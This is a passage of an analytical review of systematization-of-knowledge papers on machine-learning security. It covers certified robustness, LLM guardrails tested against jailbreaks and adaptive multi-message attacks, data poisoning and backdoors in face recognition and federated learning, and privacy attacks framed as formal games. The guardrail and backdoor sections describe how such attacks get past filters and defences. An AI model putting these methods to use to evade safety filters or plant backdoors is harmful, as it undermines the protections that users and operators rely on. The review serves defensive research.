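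Sampling also limits the radius. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Li, Xie and Li estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Even if every copy gets the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.99993. With $\sigma=0.5$, the formula gives a radius of at most 1.9, however robust the classifier is. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

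In the benchmark of smoothed classifiers, certified accuracy depended heavily on the choice of proof. At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, an early proof based on differential privacy certified 2.2% of images, while the tighter proof certified 25.4% with the same network design, training method and type of noise. Adversarial training also helped, raising certified accuracy at that radius from 22.4% to 37.2% on another network design. Higher certified accuracy can therefore come from a more robust classifier or just from a tighter proof, and the accuracy figure alone does not show which.

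### Certified accuracy from 2022 to 2026

Besides their own benchmark, Li, Xie and Li compiled a leaderboard of the best published results up to August 2022. On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, certified accuracy had reached 93.2% against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 40.06% against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, while the best classifiers achieved over 65% accuracy under strong attacks and over 90% without any. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 30.4% at a Euclidean radius of 2.

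By 2026 the largest change was in network size. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters and deterministic certificates on ImageNet, whereas most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. No layer in these networks increases distances, so the Lipschitz constant stays at or below 1 at any depth. Earlier researchers had enforced this property with heavy computation at every training step. Hu and colleagues found a method that takes little computation to keep each update within the set of distance-preserving matrices.

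They also replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They proved that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, the only convolutions that preserve distances are shifts, with or without a sign flip. At a radius of 1, their networks improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. This weakens the 2023 advice that only smoothing works at that scale, though the certificates still cover only Euclidean distance.

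Progress for ordinary ReLU networks has been slower. The training method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) beat the best earlier results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet by an average of 0.37 percentage points. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a specialised design whose layers never increase distances still did better. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves that setting out of its comparison because Lipschitz-based methods are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

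*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) takes its baselines from the SoK benchmark and reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at all three radii tested. On ImageNet, methods that first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, kept their lead but took 9 to 12 times as long. Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that sampling requires. For *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), researchers ran certification on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

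But new papers don't always compare themselves with the strongest earlier result. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents a method that certifies 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75 and beats every baseline in its comparison. Li, Xie and Li had already measured 52.4% at that radius for a network with adversarial training and pretraining, and 48.2% without the pretraining. The network designs and test samples differ, so this doesn't prove that the new method is worse.

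### Defences with side effects

Certifying that a network is robust to altered images guarantees nothing about privacy, and the training that makes a network robust can make privacy worse. Adversarial training teaches the network to give the right answer for altered copies of each training record. The network then tends to behave more distinctively on those records than on others, which makes membership inference easier.

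Duddu and colleagues collected such cases for seven defences and eight risks. Some side effects are harmful and others helpful:

- Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. It protects against membership inference, but it can leave training records closer to the boundary between classes, where a smaller change is enough to fool the model.
- Removing outliers from the training data helps against poisoning. But when the owner retrains without the records that the old model had memorised, the new model memorises others and exposes those instead.
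- Explanations of a model's decisions help people detect discrimination. They also tell an attacker where the model's boundaries are, which makes the model easier to copy.

Duddu and colleagues paired seven defences with eight risks and listed 14 of the 56 pairs as unexplored. The evidence for the other 42 is uneven. For example, nobody had measured how watermarking, in which a model's owner plants odd training examples to recognise a stolen copy later, affects any of the four privacy risks. Duddu and colleagues filled in those four pairs by analogy with experiments on poisoned data.

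They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation cause these interactions. They measure overfitting as the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$:

$$\text{mem}(i)=P(\text{right on }x_i\mid i\text{ in training})-P(\text{right on }x_i\mid i\text{ left out})$$

If a model predicts a patient's unusual diagnosis correctly 95% of the time when trained on that patient's record, and 20% of the time when trained without it, the record's memorisation score is 0.75. A model can memorise a few unusual records and still do well on new data, so a small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't show that the training records are safe.

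### Predicting an interaction from arrows

To predict how untested pairs of defence and risk would interact, Duddu and colleagues listed factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the amount of training data and the size of the model. They recorded whether each factor rises or falls with the effectiveness of each defence and with each risk. They predicted that a defence would increase a risk if a factor moves in the same direction for both, and reduce the risk if the directions differ.

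Adversarial training and membership inference, which have six factors in common, show how this works and where it gets difficult.

| Factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | up | down | lower |
| Number of rare classes | down | up | lower |
| Use of stable attributes | up | down | lower |
| Distance of records from the boundary | up | down | lower |
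| Difference in behaviour on training records | up | up | higher |
| Size of the model | up | up | higher |

Four of the six factors predict a lower risk, but the published experiments found a higher risk. The method gets this right only because an expert decides which factor dominates, and most inference attacks depend on differences in behaviour. Relying on expert judgement is sensible, but it makes the method hard to refute, because an expert who already knows the result can pick the factor that fits when the factors disagree.

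Duddu and colleagues report that their predictions agree with most of the known interactions. This agreement is weak support for their method, because they used the same literature to draw the arrows and to check the predictions. For adversarial training and membership inference, they cite the same earlier study for both the arrow that determines the prediction and the observed result.

Predictions about untested pairs are better evidence. Duddu and colleagues tested two such pairs, which they chose because they already had the code, and used one dataset of US census records for both.

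The first prediction was that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs. With 10 attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. The effect was also predicted to fade with more attributes, and it did with 20 or 30. This is a fairly good test, since the theory could have failed on either point.

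The second prediction was that releasing explanations would help an attacker learn the make-up of the training data. The attacker had to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the data, so guessing would be right half the time. With 15 attributes and one type of explanation, the attack was right 81% of the time. This shows that explanations contain information about the training data. Showing that releasing them increases the risk would also require a comparison with an attack that uses only the model's ordinary predictions, which Duddu and colleagues say was not their goal.

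They also predicted that this attack would get weaker as the number of attributes grew. With the same type of explanation, its accuracy fell to 66% at 25 attributes and to 50% at 35. But in a separate test of model size, the attack was right 70% of the time against the largest network, which, judging by its parameter count, used all 42 attributes. The other two types of explanation also leaked more at 42 attributes than at 35. The trend therefore seems to reverse, and the paper doesn't explain why.

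Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows correlations, not causes. It also makes no prediction for some pairs, such as explanations and evasion, because they share no factor in the table.

### Guardrails for language models

Certificates do little against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce harmful output it would normally refuse. An attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, so there is no small distance to certify. Many companies instead use guardrails, which are separate filters that check the model's inputs or outputs.

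Wang, Ji and colleagues classify guardrails along six dimensions:

- when they act: before, during or after the model writes its response;
- how they decide: with fixed rules, a trained classifier or another language model;
- how much they examine at once: single words, a whole text or a whole conversation;
- whether they only read the prompt or also alter it;
- whether they need access to the model's internals;
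- whether they give reasons for their decisions.

The experiments do not always follow these definitions. The taxonomy defines a "session-level" guardrail as one that checks the whole conversation. In their tests, Wang, Ji and colleagues use the term for guardrails that check a prompt together with its response, which may be only one exchange. These guardrails did badly against attacks spread over several messages, but we can't infer from this how a guardrail that checked the whole conversation would do.

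They measured security in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that end in a clearly harmful response, as judged by GPT-4o. The pass rate is the share that the guardrail fails to flag. They also recorded how much delay and memory each guardrail added, and the share of harmless prompts it blocked.

They tested 13 versions of nine guardrails against nine sets of attacks. The table shows some of the results for attacks on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The rank comes from a composite score that averages all five measures.

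| Guardrail | Attack success | Attacks not flagged | Rank out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | | |
| GuardReasoner, checks prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% | 13 |
| GuardReasoner, checks responses | 14.1% | 14.1% | 11 |
| WildGuard, checks responses | 15.8% | 15.8% | 4 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 1 |
| Perplexity Filter | 23.9% | 95.8% | 9 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 49.0% | 12 |

Prompt Guard, a small classifier, missed most attacks, but the attack success rate was still low because Llama-3 refused many of the prompts that got through. The rate therefore measures the guardrail and the model together. Attacks succeeded much more often on Vicuna-13B, which has weaker safety training.

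SmoothLLM, which randomly alters copies of a prompt and takes a vote, seems to have made little difference in most tests and failed badly in one, a set of multi-message attacks where the success rate was 89.3% with SmoothLLM and 22.7% without it. That set accounts for nearly all of SmoothLLM's apparent disadvantage compared with no guardrail. Over the other eight sets, the success rate averaged 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% without it.

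The strongest multi-message attack, which adjusts its prompts to the system it faces, succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail. GradientCuff, which examines the model's gradients, reduced this to 64%, but with every other guardrail the attack still succeeded at least 85% of the time. Six of the nine attack sets used prompts that were fixed in advance or tailored only to the language model, so a low success rate on those sets is weak evidence that a guardrail can stop adaptive attacks.

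Guardrails also differed in how often they blocked harmless requests. One version of SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The highest rate for any guardrail on ordinary instructions was 8.3%. WildGuard blocked over 10% of the dangerous-looking prompts when it checked only the prompt, and under 5% when it also checked the response. Checking the response is slower because the model has to finish writing it first.

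### How much fits on one scale

The composite score is the most ambitious attempt in these SoK papers to put everything on one scale, but it produces odd rankings. GuardReasoner's prompt checker had the lowest attack success rate but ranked last because it was slow and used a lot of memory. A system with no guardrail would score about 0.67 out of 1, ahead of seven of the 13 guardrails, because it adds no delay, needs no memory and blocks no harmless prompts.

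The ranking depends on the choice of weights. With equal weights, delay and memory together make up 40% of the score. Counting only attack success and blocked harmless prompts moves the version of GuardReasoner that checks responses from eleventh place to first. Wang, Ji and colleagues say that the best defence depends on the situation, but a ranked list makes that easy to overlook.

Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it measures only one thing. Two methods are directly comparable if they use the same images, the same kind of distance and the same radius. Even so, a deterministic method's proof is a different claim from a probabilistic method's statistical guarantee. Li, Xie and Li kept the two kinds of method apart in their benchmark, but their leaderboard ranks them together and marks the probabilistic results with an asterisk. Certified accuracy also doesn't measure running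 time, except through the 60-second limit, or robustness to attackers who aren't limited to small changes.

Duddu and colleagues' framework has no common scale, since it predicts only whether a risk goes up or down. A hospital deciding whether to use adversarial training would want to know how many more patients' records the training would expose and how much robustness it would add. The sizes of the effects in their two experiments can't be compared either, because one experiment measures reconstruction error and the other measures the accuracy of a guess.

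One can also compare defences without weighting the measures, by checking whether one defence is at least as good as another on every measure. In the published guardrail scores, this method ranks only one of the 78 possible pairs, with Prompt Guard beating GradSafe on all five measures. For every other pair, the choice depends on how much a successful attack, a blocked customer or an extra half-second harms the company that runs the system.

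## What SoK papers did with poisoning and backdoors

Certificates and guardrails protect a trained model, but poisoning happens during training. Papernot and colleagues gave poisoning about a page in their 2016 preprint and didn't include a table of poisoning attacks like the one they made for inference attacks. Nearly all the work they found concerned classifiers. They noted that an attacker who poisons training data needs to know something about the learning algorithm, which isn't true of every attack on a trained model.

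Later SoK papers did little to fill the gap. Systematizing SoK's *SoK Papers in IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* lists no title from 2010 to 2025 that names poisoning or backdoors. The same index has none for USENIX Security (2024 and 2025), EuroS&P (2017 to 2026) or NDSS (2026). SaTML's list has one, from 2026. Across these five venues, at least three titles concern adversarial examples or robustness to them, and at least five concern privacy attacks on models. The difference between one title and three could easily be chance, so the gap is clear only in comparison with privacy. Titles also miss some coverage of poisoning. Duddu and colleagues included it among their eight risks, and a 2023 paper at the IEEE Symposium covers tools against face recognition, some of which work by poisoning photographs.

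### The Kearns and Li bound

The main theoretical result in the preprint's discussion of poisoning comes from Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who asked how much tampering any learning algorithm can tolerate. In their model, an adversary controls each training example with probability $\beta$ and can replace it with anything. An algorithm can guarantee an error rate of $\epsilon$ only if

$$\beta\le\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

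For an error rate of 10%, the limit is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1% of the training data.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose two possible rules for labelling data agree everywhere except in one region, which contains 10% of ordinary data. The attacker controls 91 of the 1,000 training records. Of the 909 honest records, about 91 fall in the disputed region and have the right label. The attacker's 91 records are all inputs from that region with the opposite label. The labels there are now evenly split, so no algorithm can determine which rule is right, and one that learns the wrong rule will mislabel 10% of ordinary data. The split is even when $\beta=(1-\beta)\epsilon$, and solving this for $\beta$ gives the bound.

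The bound limits what the best possible algorithm can guarantee. A particular algorithm may fail with much less tampering, as SpamBayes did when Nelson and colleagues controlled 1% of its training messages. The bound also doesn't cover backdoors, because $\epsilon$ is the average error on ordinary data, and a backdoor can leave that error almost unchanged.

### Flipped labels

The preprint also reports experiments by Biggio and others on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. An attacker who could change only the labels had to flip about 40% of them at random to degrade the classifier. Flipping 30% had a comparable effect when the attacker chose points that the model classified with confidence.

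Both figures are far above 9.1%, but they don't contradict the bound. Random flips are spread over all the data, while the attacker in the example puts every false label where it does the most harm. With two classes, flipping half the labels at random leaves no information in them, so needing 40% means the classifier coped with random errors rather well. Papernot and colleagues doubted that the result would carry over to problems with more classes. They also pointed out that choosing labels well takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train a new model to measure the effect of each candidate.

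### One backdoor in a face recognition system

The SaTML paper is Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues' *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (2026). Most earlier studies put a backdoor in one model and tested that model alone, but a working system runs several models in sequence. A detector finds the face and marks the eyes and mouth, software straightens the image, an antispoofer checks that the face is live and not a photograph, and an extractor turns the face into a list of numbers to compare with those on file.

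In the attack, somebody poisons the training data of one of these models. An insider then enrols while wearing a trigger, such as a printed pattern. Anyone who later wears the same trigger should match the insider. Le Roux and colleagues tested 15 attack scenarios on 20 systems, built from two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors. They measured success with a survival rate:

$$\text{SR}=P(\text{detected})\times P(\text{passes as live})\times P(\text{matches})$$

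The table shows some results for one of the 20 systems. Each probability is calculated only over the faces that passed the previous stage. The wave is a faint striped pattern over the whole face, and the patch is a small square.

| Model with the backdoor | Trigger | Detected | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
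| Detector | patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Antispoofer | wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Antispoofer | patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Extractor | wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Extractor | patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

The detector was a better target than the extractor, which most earlier work had attacked. A backdoored detector misplaces the eyes and mouth, so the software tilts the face, and a clean extractor then confuses different people. With the patch, the clean extractor matched 83.3% of pairs of different people when the faces were tilted, compared with 2.9% when they were not.

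The results for the wave are harder to interpret, because it seems to work almost as well without a backdoor. A clean antispoofer passed 79.4% of live faces with the wave, and a clean extractor matched 89.6% of pairs. Multiplying these by the detection rate gives

$$0.942\times0.794\times0.896\approx0.67$$

So roughly 67% of attempts might succeed against an untampered system, compared with 71.3% when the extractor has a backdoor. The 67% is only an estimate, since the 89.6% comes from images of spoofed faces, but the table has no measured baseline. The patch gives much better evidence that the extractor's backdoor works, and the antispoofer stopped about four in five attempts that used it.

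An attacker needs very little poisoned data. With the patch, one extractor still learned the backdoor almost perfectly when 1 in 2,000 training images was poisoned, but not when 1 in 10,000 was. Le Roux and colleagues think that at the lower rate the model forgets the trigger between the rare batches that contain it.

They also tried the attack with real objects. They trained an extractor to respond to a beige sticky note and, over two days, photographed ten people holding one. About 70% of attempts succeeded with photographs from the same day, but only about 20% with photographs from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. The lower figure is more realistic, because an insider normally enrols long before the attacker arrives.

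Most of this is new experimental work. Le Roux and colleagues also added a defence, which removes the ten identities that the extractor learns fastest early in training, reasoning that a trigger is easier to learn than a face. It stopped the backdoor in all five extractors. The triggers and most of the attack methods came from earlier work, and the paper's contribution was to test them on complete systems.

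### Poisoning when many devices train one model

In federated learning, a server sends a model to many devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server combines the updates they send back. The server never sees the data, so it can't check it for poisoned examples. An attacker who controls some of the devices can tamper with their data, or skip the training and send back any update. Researchers call the second approach model poisoning and have mostly studied it separately from data poisoning.

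Heyi Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both in a preprint, *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, with two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data among devices, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table shows the model's accuracy under some of the model poisoning attacks, averaged over the defences, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

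| What the malicious devices send | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates (no attack) | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Their real update with the signs reversed | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| ALIE: small shifts within the normal spread of updates | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| MinMax: an update no further from honest ones than they are from each other | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Fang: an update designed to get past a particular defence | 60.9% | 50.5% |

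On CIFAR-10, sending random noise did as much damage as the most elaborate attack. ALIE was among the strongest attacks on MNIST but did almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ALIE's formula for setting the size of the shift, which gave values that were too small, and say that an attacker would have to tune the size by hand. A real attacker might well do that, so the ranking partly measures how well each attack works without tuning, which isn't the same as how dangerous it is.

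The same is true of backdoors. BadNets, a simple 2017 attack that stamps a trigger on some training images and changes their labels, had the highest average success rate on both datasets, at 73.3% and 74.2%. Neurotoxin, a later attack designed to make backdoors last longer, has more settings to adjust and reached 52.2% and 25.5%.

On MNIST, simply averaging all the updates, with no defence, gave a mean accuracy of 62.4% under model poisoning, and six of the 17 defences did worse. FLTrust did best, at 92.0%, but it gives the server a small clean dataset to compare updates with, which the server may not have. It was also the only defence that averaged about 80% accuracy when the devices held different kinds of data, as people's phones usually do. Some defences against model poisoning also worked well against backdoors, which had been missed when the two were tested separately.

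### An audit of 183 backdoor defences

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), another preprint, reviews how researchers test backdoor defences. It covers 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Researchers tested over 73% of the defences on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden.

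About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences, a real but modest difference. The preprint's introduction describes tests against adaptive attackers as almost nonexistent, which its own count contradicts. However, a paper that mentions an adaptive attacker may still have tested a weak one.

Abad and colleagues then re-tested 16 defences against five attacks on three datasets. PDB and NAD did best on the easier datasets, but neither worked on ImageNet. Only Metasift, which filters the data before training starts, worked there. It kept the attack's success rate at 1% or less and ordinary accuracy between about 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, against an attack that leaves all labels correct, Metasift stopped the backdoor only by cutting ordinary accuracy below 10%.

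### The same work outside the format

Other researchers published similar work without the SoK label. Biggio and Roli helped write *Wild Patterns Reloaked*, a long survey of poisoning, and Fendley, Staley and colleagues published *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* in 2025. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021, re-ran published attacks under equal conditions and found that inconsistent experiments explained much of their reported success. The two SoK preprints made similar complaints four years later.

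*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, is the closest match to Zhang and colleagues' work. Like them, it found that several popular attacks and defences did worse than their inventors had reported. It also reviewed the attackers' published code and found bugs in several attacks that had inflated the results. Zhang and colleagues read code too, and found that some papers had used a different training algorithm from the one they named. Neither finding depended on the SoK format. An SoK paper could add a taxonomy that covers both kinds of poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues provided one.

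### Why there are so few

The explanations for the thin coverage are all conjecture, though some have evidence. One is that backdoors are a young subject. In Abad and colleagues' count, the nine conferences published seven papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2020 and 51 in 2023 alone. Most calls for SoK papers ask for an established area, which may explain why none appeared before about 2022. But poisoning is much older, and gradient inversion, the reconstruction of a device's private data from its updates, is also a recent subject, yet USENIX Security published two SoK papers on it in 2025.

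Another possible explanation is where the research is published. Nearly three quarters of the papers in the same count came from AI conferences, which have no SoK track. However, much of the research on adversarial examples also appears at those conferences, and SoK papers still covered it.

Computing time probably matters more. Researchers can test an adversarial example on a finished model, but to test poisoned data they usually have to train a new model for every combination of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. That would discourage SoK papers that run experiments, but not those that only offer a taxonomy.

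A new taxonomy would have risked rejection from the IEEE Symposium, which rejects surveys that offer no new insight, because surveys such as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* had already organised the subject. Outsiders can't tell whether reviewers actually turned down SoK papers on poisoning for this reason.

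## Defining privacy attacks as formal games

SoK papers have covered privacy attacks more thoroughly than poisoning, and one is entirely about definitions. In *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers describe an attacker's goals and abilities in subtly different ways, which makes their results hard to combine. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2022) had raised a similar problem in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, where they noted that papers often report an attack's success rate without making clear which records and models it covers.

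Their solution was the security game from cryptography, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum later applied to adversarial examples. A "challenger" follows a fixed procedure that hides a secret, and an adversary sees certain outputs and guesses the secret. For encryption, the adversary might choose two messages, receive one of them encrypted, and guess which it was. The leak is measured by how much the adversary's success rate exceeds chance.

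SoK authors had compared games before, in a 2015 paper on game-based definitions of ballot privacy that is listed in Systematizing SoK's index of SoK papers. David Evans, one of Salem's co-authors, had suggested a canonical attacker model after the Berkeley workshop.

Salem and colleagues defined five privacy risks as games: membership inference, attribute inference, property inference, data reconstruction and differential privacy distinguishability. Several of these games already existed in some form, and the SoK paper put them in one notation.

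### The membership inference game

The best-known version comes from Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. It has five steps:

1. The challenger draws a training set $S$ of $n$ records at random from a population $D$.
2. The challenger trains a model on $S$.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
4. On heads, the challenger picks a random record from $S$. On tails, it draws a fresh record from $D$. It gives this record to the adversary, who can also use the model and knows $n$ and $D$.
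5. The adversary answers "member" or "fresh" and wins if the answer is right.

Random guessing wins half the time, so Yeom and colleagues rescale the result:

$$\text{Adv}=2\Pr[\text{correct}]-1$$

An adversary that always wins has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses at random has an advantage of 0. Suppose we play 1,000 rounds, 500 with each side of the coin. The adversary guesses "member" for 350 of the 500 members and for 200 of the 500 fresh records. It is right 350 + 300 = 650 times, or 65% of the time, so its advantage is 0.30. This is also the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, 0.70 − 0.40.

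An adversary can do well in this game simply by guessing "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. If a spam filter is right on 98% of its training messages and 83% of new ones, this attack has an advantage of 0.98 − 0.83 = 0.15. Yeom and colleagues proved that the attack's advantage always equals this gap between training and test accuracy. Any classifier that overfits therefore leaks membership, even to an attacker who trains no models of their own.

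They also proved that membership inference doesn't require overfitting. A dishonest programmer can alter the training procedure so that the model gives prearranged answers to strange inputs computed from each training record with a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can then tell almost perfectly whether a record was in the training data, while the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

In step 4, Yeom and colleagues draw the fresh record from the whole population, so it may be in the training set. Excluding the training records is a small change, but it can reveal whether a record is a member. Suppose 30% of people give exactly the same answers to a survey. A large training set will almost certainly contain those answers, so under the stricter rule the challenger can present them only when it has drawn a member. An adversary who says "member" whenever those answers appear has an advantage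 of 0.30 without looking at the model.

Researchers still state this step differently. In their slides for *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Yeom and colleagues for the earlier game but state it with the stricter rule.

### Attribute inference and property inference

In the attribute inference game, the challenger hides part of the record in step 4, and the adversary has to fill it in. For example, the adversary might get a patient's age, hospital and length of stay, and have to guess whether the patient has diabetes.

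The formula for advantage has to change too, because chance is no longer 50%. If 95% of patients don't have the disease, an adversary who always says "no" is right 95% of the time without learning anything from the model. Yeom and colleagues therefore subtract the adversary's success rate on fresh records from its success rate on members. If an adversary guesses the attribute correctly for 80% of members and 65% of fresh patients, its advantage is 0.15.

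They also considered a different baseline, the best guess somebody could make without the model. If that guess is right 60% of the time, the advantage is 0.20. The extra 0.05 comes from what the model learned about patients in general, such as a link between weight and diabetes. The second definition counts this as a leak, while the first treats it as ordinary statistics.

In the property inference game, the challenger first flips a coin to choose between two versions of the population, then draws the training set from the chosen version. The adversary sees only the model and guesses which version was chosen. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2022) gives the example of a company's spam filter. In one version of the population, 80% of the emails have a negative tone, and in the other, 50% do. Near the end of a financial quarter, an outsider who knew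 which version was true might infer that the company is doing badly.

Duddu and colleagues played this game by trying to infer the share of women in a model's training data. Their best success rate was 81%, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.62.

That number is hard to interpret, because two very different populations are easier to tell apart than two similar ones. Suri and Evans convert it into a number of records. They bound how often anybody could guess correctly after seeing $n$ records drawn directly from the population. For the spam example, the bound is

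$$\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{0.5}{0.8}\right)^{n}}$$

An attack that is right 90% of the time is possible only if $n$ is at least 2.2, so the filter leaks at least as much about the emails' tone as two randomly chosen emails would. In some of the experiments, attacks revealed as much as dozens of records would.

The game requires the adversary to have two definite hypotheses. Suri and Evans acknowledge that it doesn't directly cover an attacker who estimates the percentage, although they demonstrated such attacks.

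### Data reconstruction and differential privacy

In the data reconstruction game, the challenger doesn't give the adversary the target record. The adversary has to produce it. Since an exact copy is often too much to ask, the game sets an error measure $\ell$ and a threshold $\eta$, and the adversary wins if its version $\hat z$ of the record $z$ satisfies

$$\ell(z,\hat z)\le\eta$$

For a photograph of a car, the error measure might consider only the number plate and ignore the background.

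In one widely used version, by Borja Balle, Giovanni Cherubin and Jamie Hayes, the adversary knows every training record except the target. Cherubin also co-wrote the SoK paper.

The differential privacy game gives the adversary even more power by letting it choose two datasets that differ in a single record. The challenger flips a coin to pick one, trains a model on it and publishes the model. The adversary then guesses which dataset was used.

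Differential privacy is a limit on how much one record can affect the output. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy with Applications to Noise Calibration and Auditing*, give the standard definition. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_0$ and $D_1$ that differ in one record and any set $T$ of possible outputs,

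$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in T]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ allows a small departure from the limit. The adversary's advantage in the game is then at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

With $\delta=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound on the adversary's advantage is about 0.05, so no adversary is right more than about 52.5% of the time. The advantage can reach 0.46 with $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.99 with $\varepsilon=5$, which is almost no protection in this game.

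### How the games relate

Because the games share a notation, researchers can prove that protection in one game implies protection in another. Salem and colleagues proved known relations of this kind in their framework and found some new ones.

The usual method is a reduction, which turns a successful attacker in one game into a successful attacker in another. Yeom and colleagues had already built one from attribute inference to membership inference. We can apply it to the attacker who guesses diabetes correctly for 80% of members and 65% of fresh patients. In the membership game, we receive a complete patient record, hide the diabetes entry, and ask this attacker to fill it in. We say "member" if the guess matches the real entry. This happens for 80% of members and 65% of fresh patients, so our membership advantage is 0.15, the same as the attacker's attribute advantage.

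So if no membership attack against a model has an advantage above 0.05, no attribute attack does either. Yeom and colleagues had no similar result in the opposite direction. The reduction also works only with their first definition of attribute advantage, because under the second an attacker can score well using general facts about patients.

Differential privacy protects against membership inference because the limit on the differential privacy game holds for every pair of datasets that differ in one record. Replacing the target record in the training set with another record produces such a pair, so the limit also holds when the challenger draws the records at random. Yeom and colleagues published a looser limit, $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, which is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.69 because it exceeds 1.

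A small average membership advantage does not guarantee differential privacy. Suppose a training program is perfectly private except that it prints the record of any patient with a one-in-a-million disease. A random training set of 1,000 patients will almost never include such a patient, so the average membership advantage is tiny. In the differential privacy game, the adversary can include such a patient in only one of the two datasets and win every time.

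Differential privacy doesn't protect against property inference, because it hides the contribution of a single record and the attacker wants to learn about the whole population. Suri and Evans wrote in 2022 that no known defence worked against these attacks, and that removing the sensitive attribute from the data doesn't help when other attributes correlate with it.

In their case study, Salem and colleagues took an attack that earlier researchers had described as a variant of membership inference, and proved that it combines membership inference with property inference. A simplified example with two hospitals shows how such a proof works. An attacker has the record of a patient from hospital A. The model was trained either on hospital A's data, including this patient, or on data from hospital B. Suppose the attacker says "member" with these probabilities:

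| Training data | Says "member" |
|---|---|
| Hospital A, with the patient | 80% |
| Hospital A, without the patient | 55% |
| Hospital B | 45% |

The attack's apparent advantage is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. The middle row, which the original experiment would omit, shows that 0.25 of this comes from the patient's own record and 0.10 from recognising which hospital supplied the data. Cryptographers call this method game hopping. They change the game one line at a time and add up how much each change can help the adversary. Some membership inference experiments on language models have the same flaw as the original experiment, because their members and non-members come from different sources.

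### One name for two games

Suri and Evans pointed out that "attribute inference" usually means guessing a missing value in one person's record, but that some papers use it for guessing a statistic of the whole training set, which is property inference. Differential privacy limits the success of the first attack, as measured by Yeom's advantage, but does little about the second.

"Data reconstruction" also has two meanings, even within SoK papers. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) defines it as recovering the entire training set, so the attacker has to produce a dataset of the same size as the original. The paper mentions the attack by Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, which recovers one missing record, but leaves it out of the study because its attacker already knows all the others.

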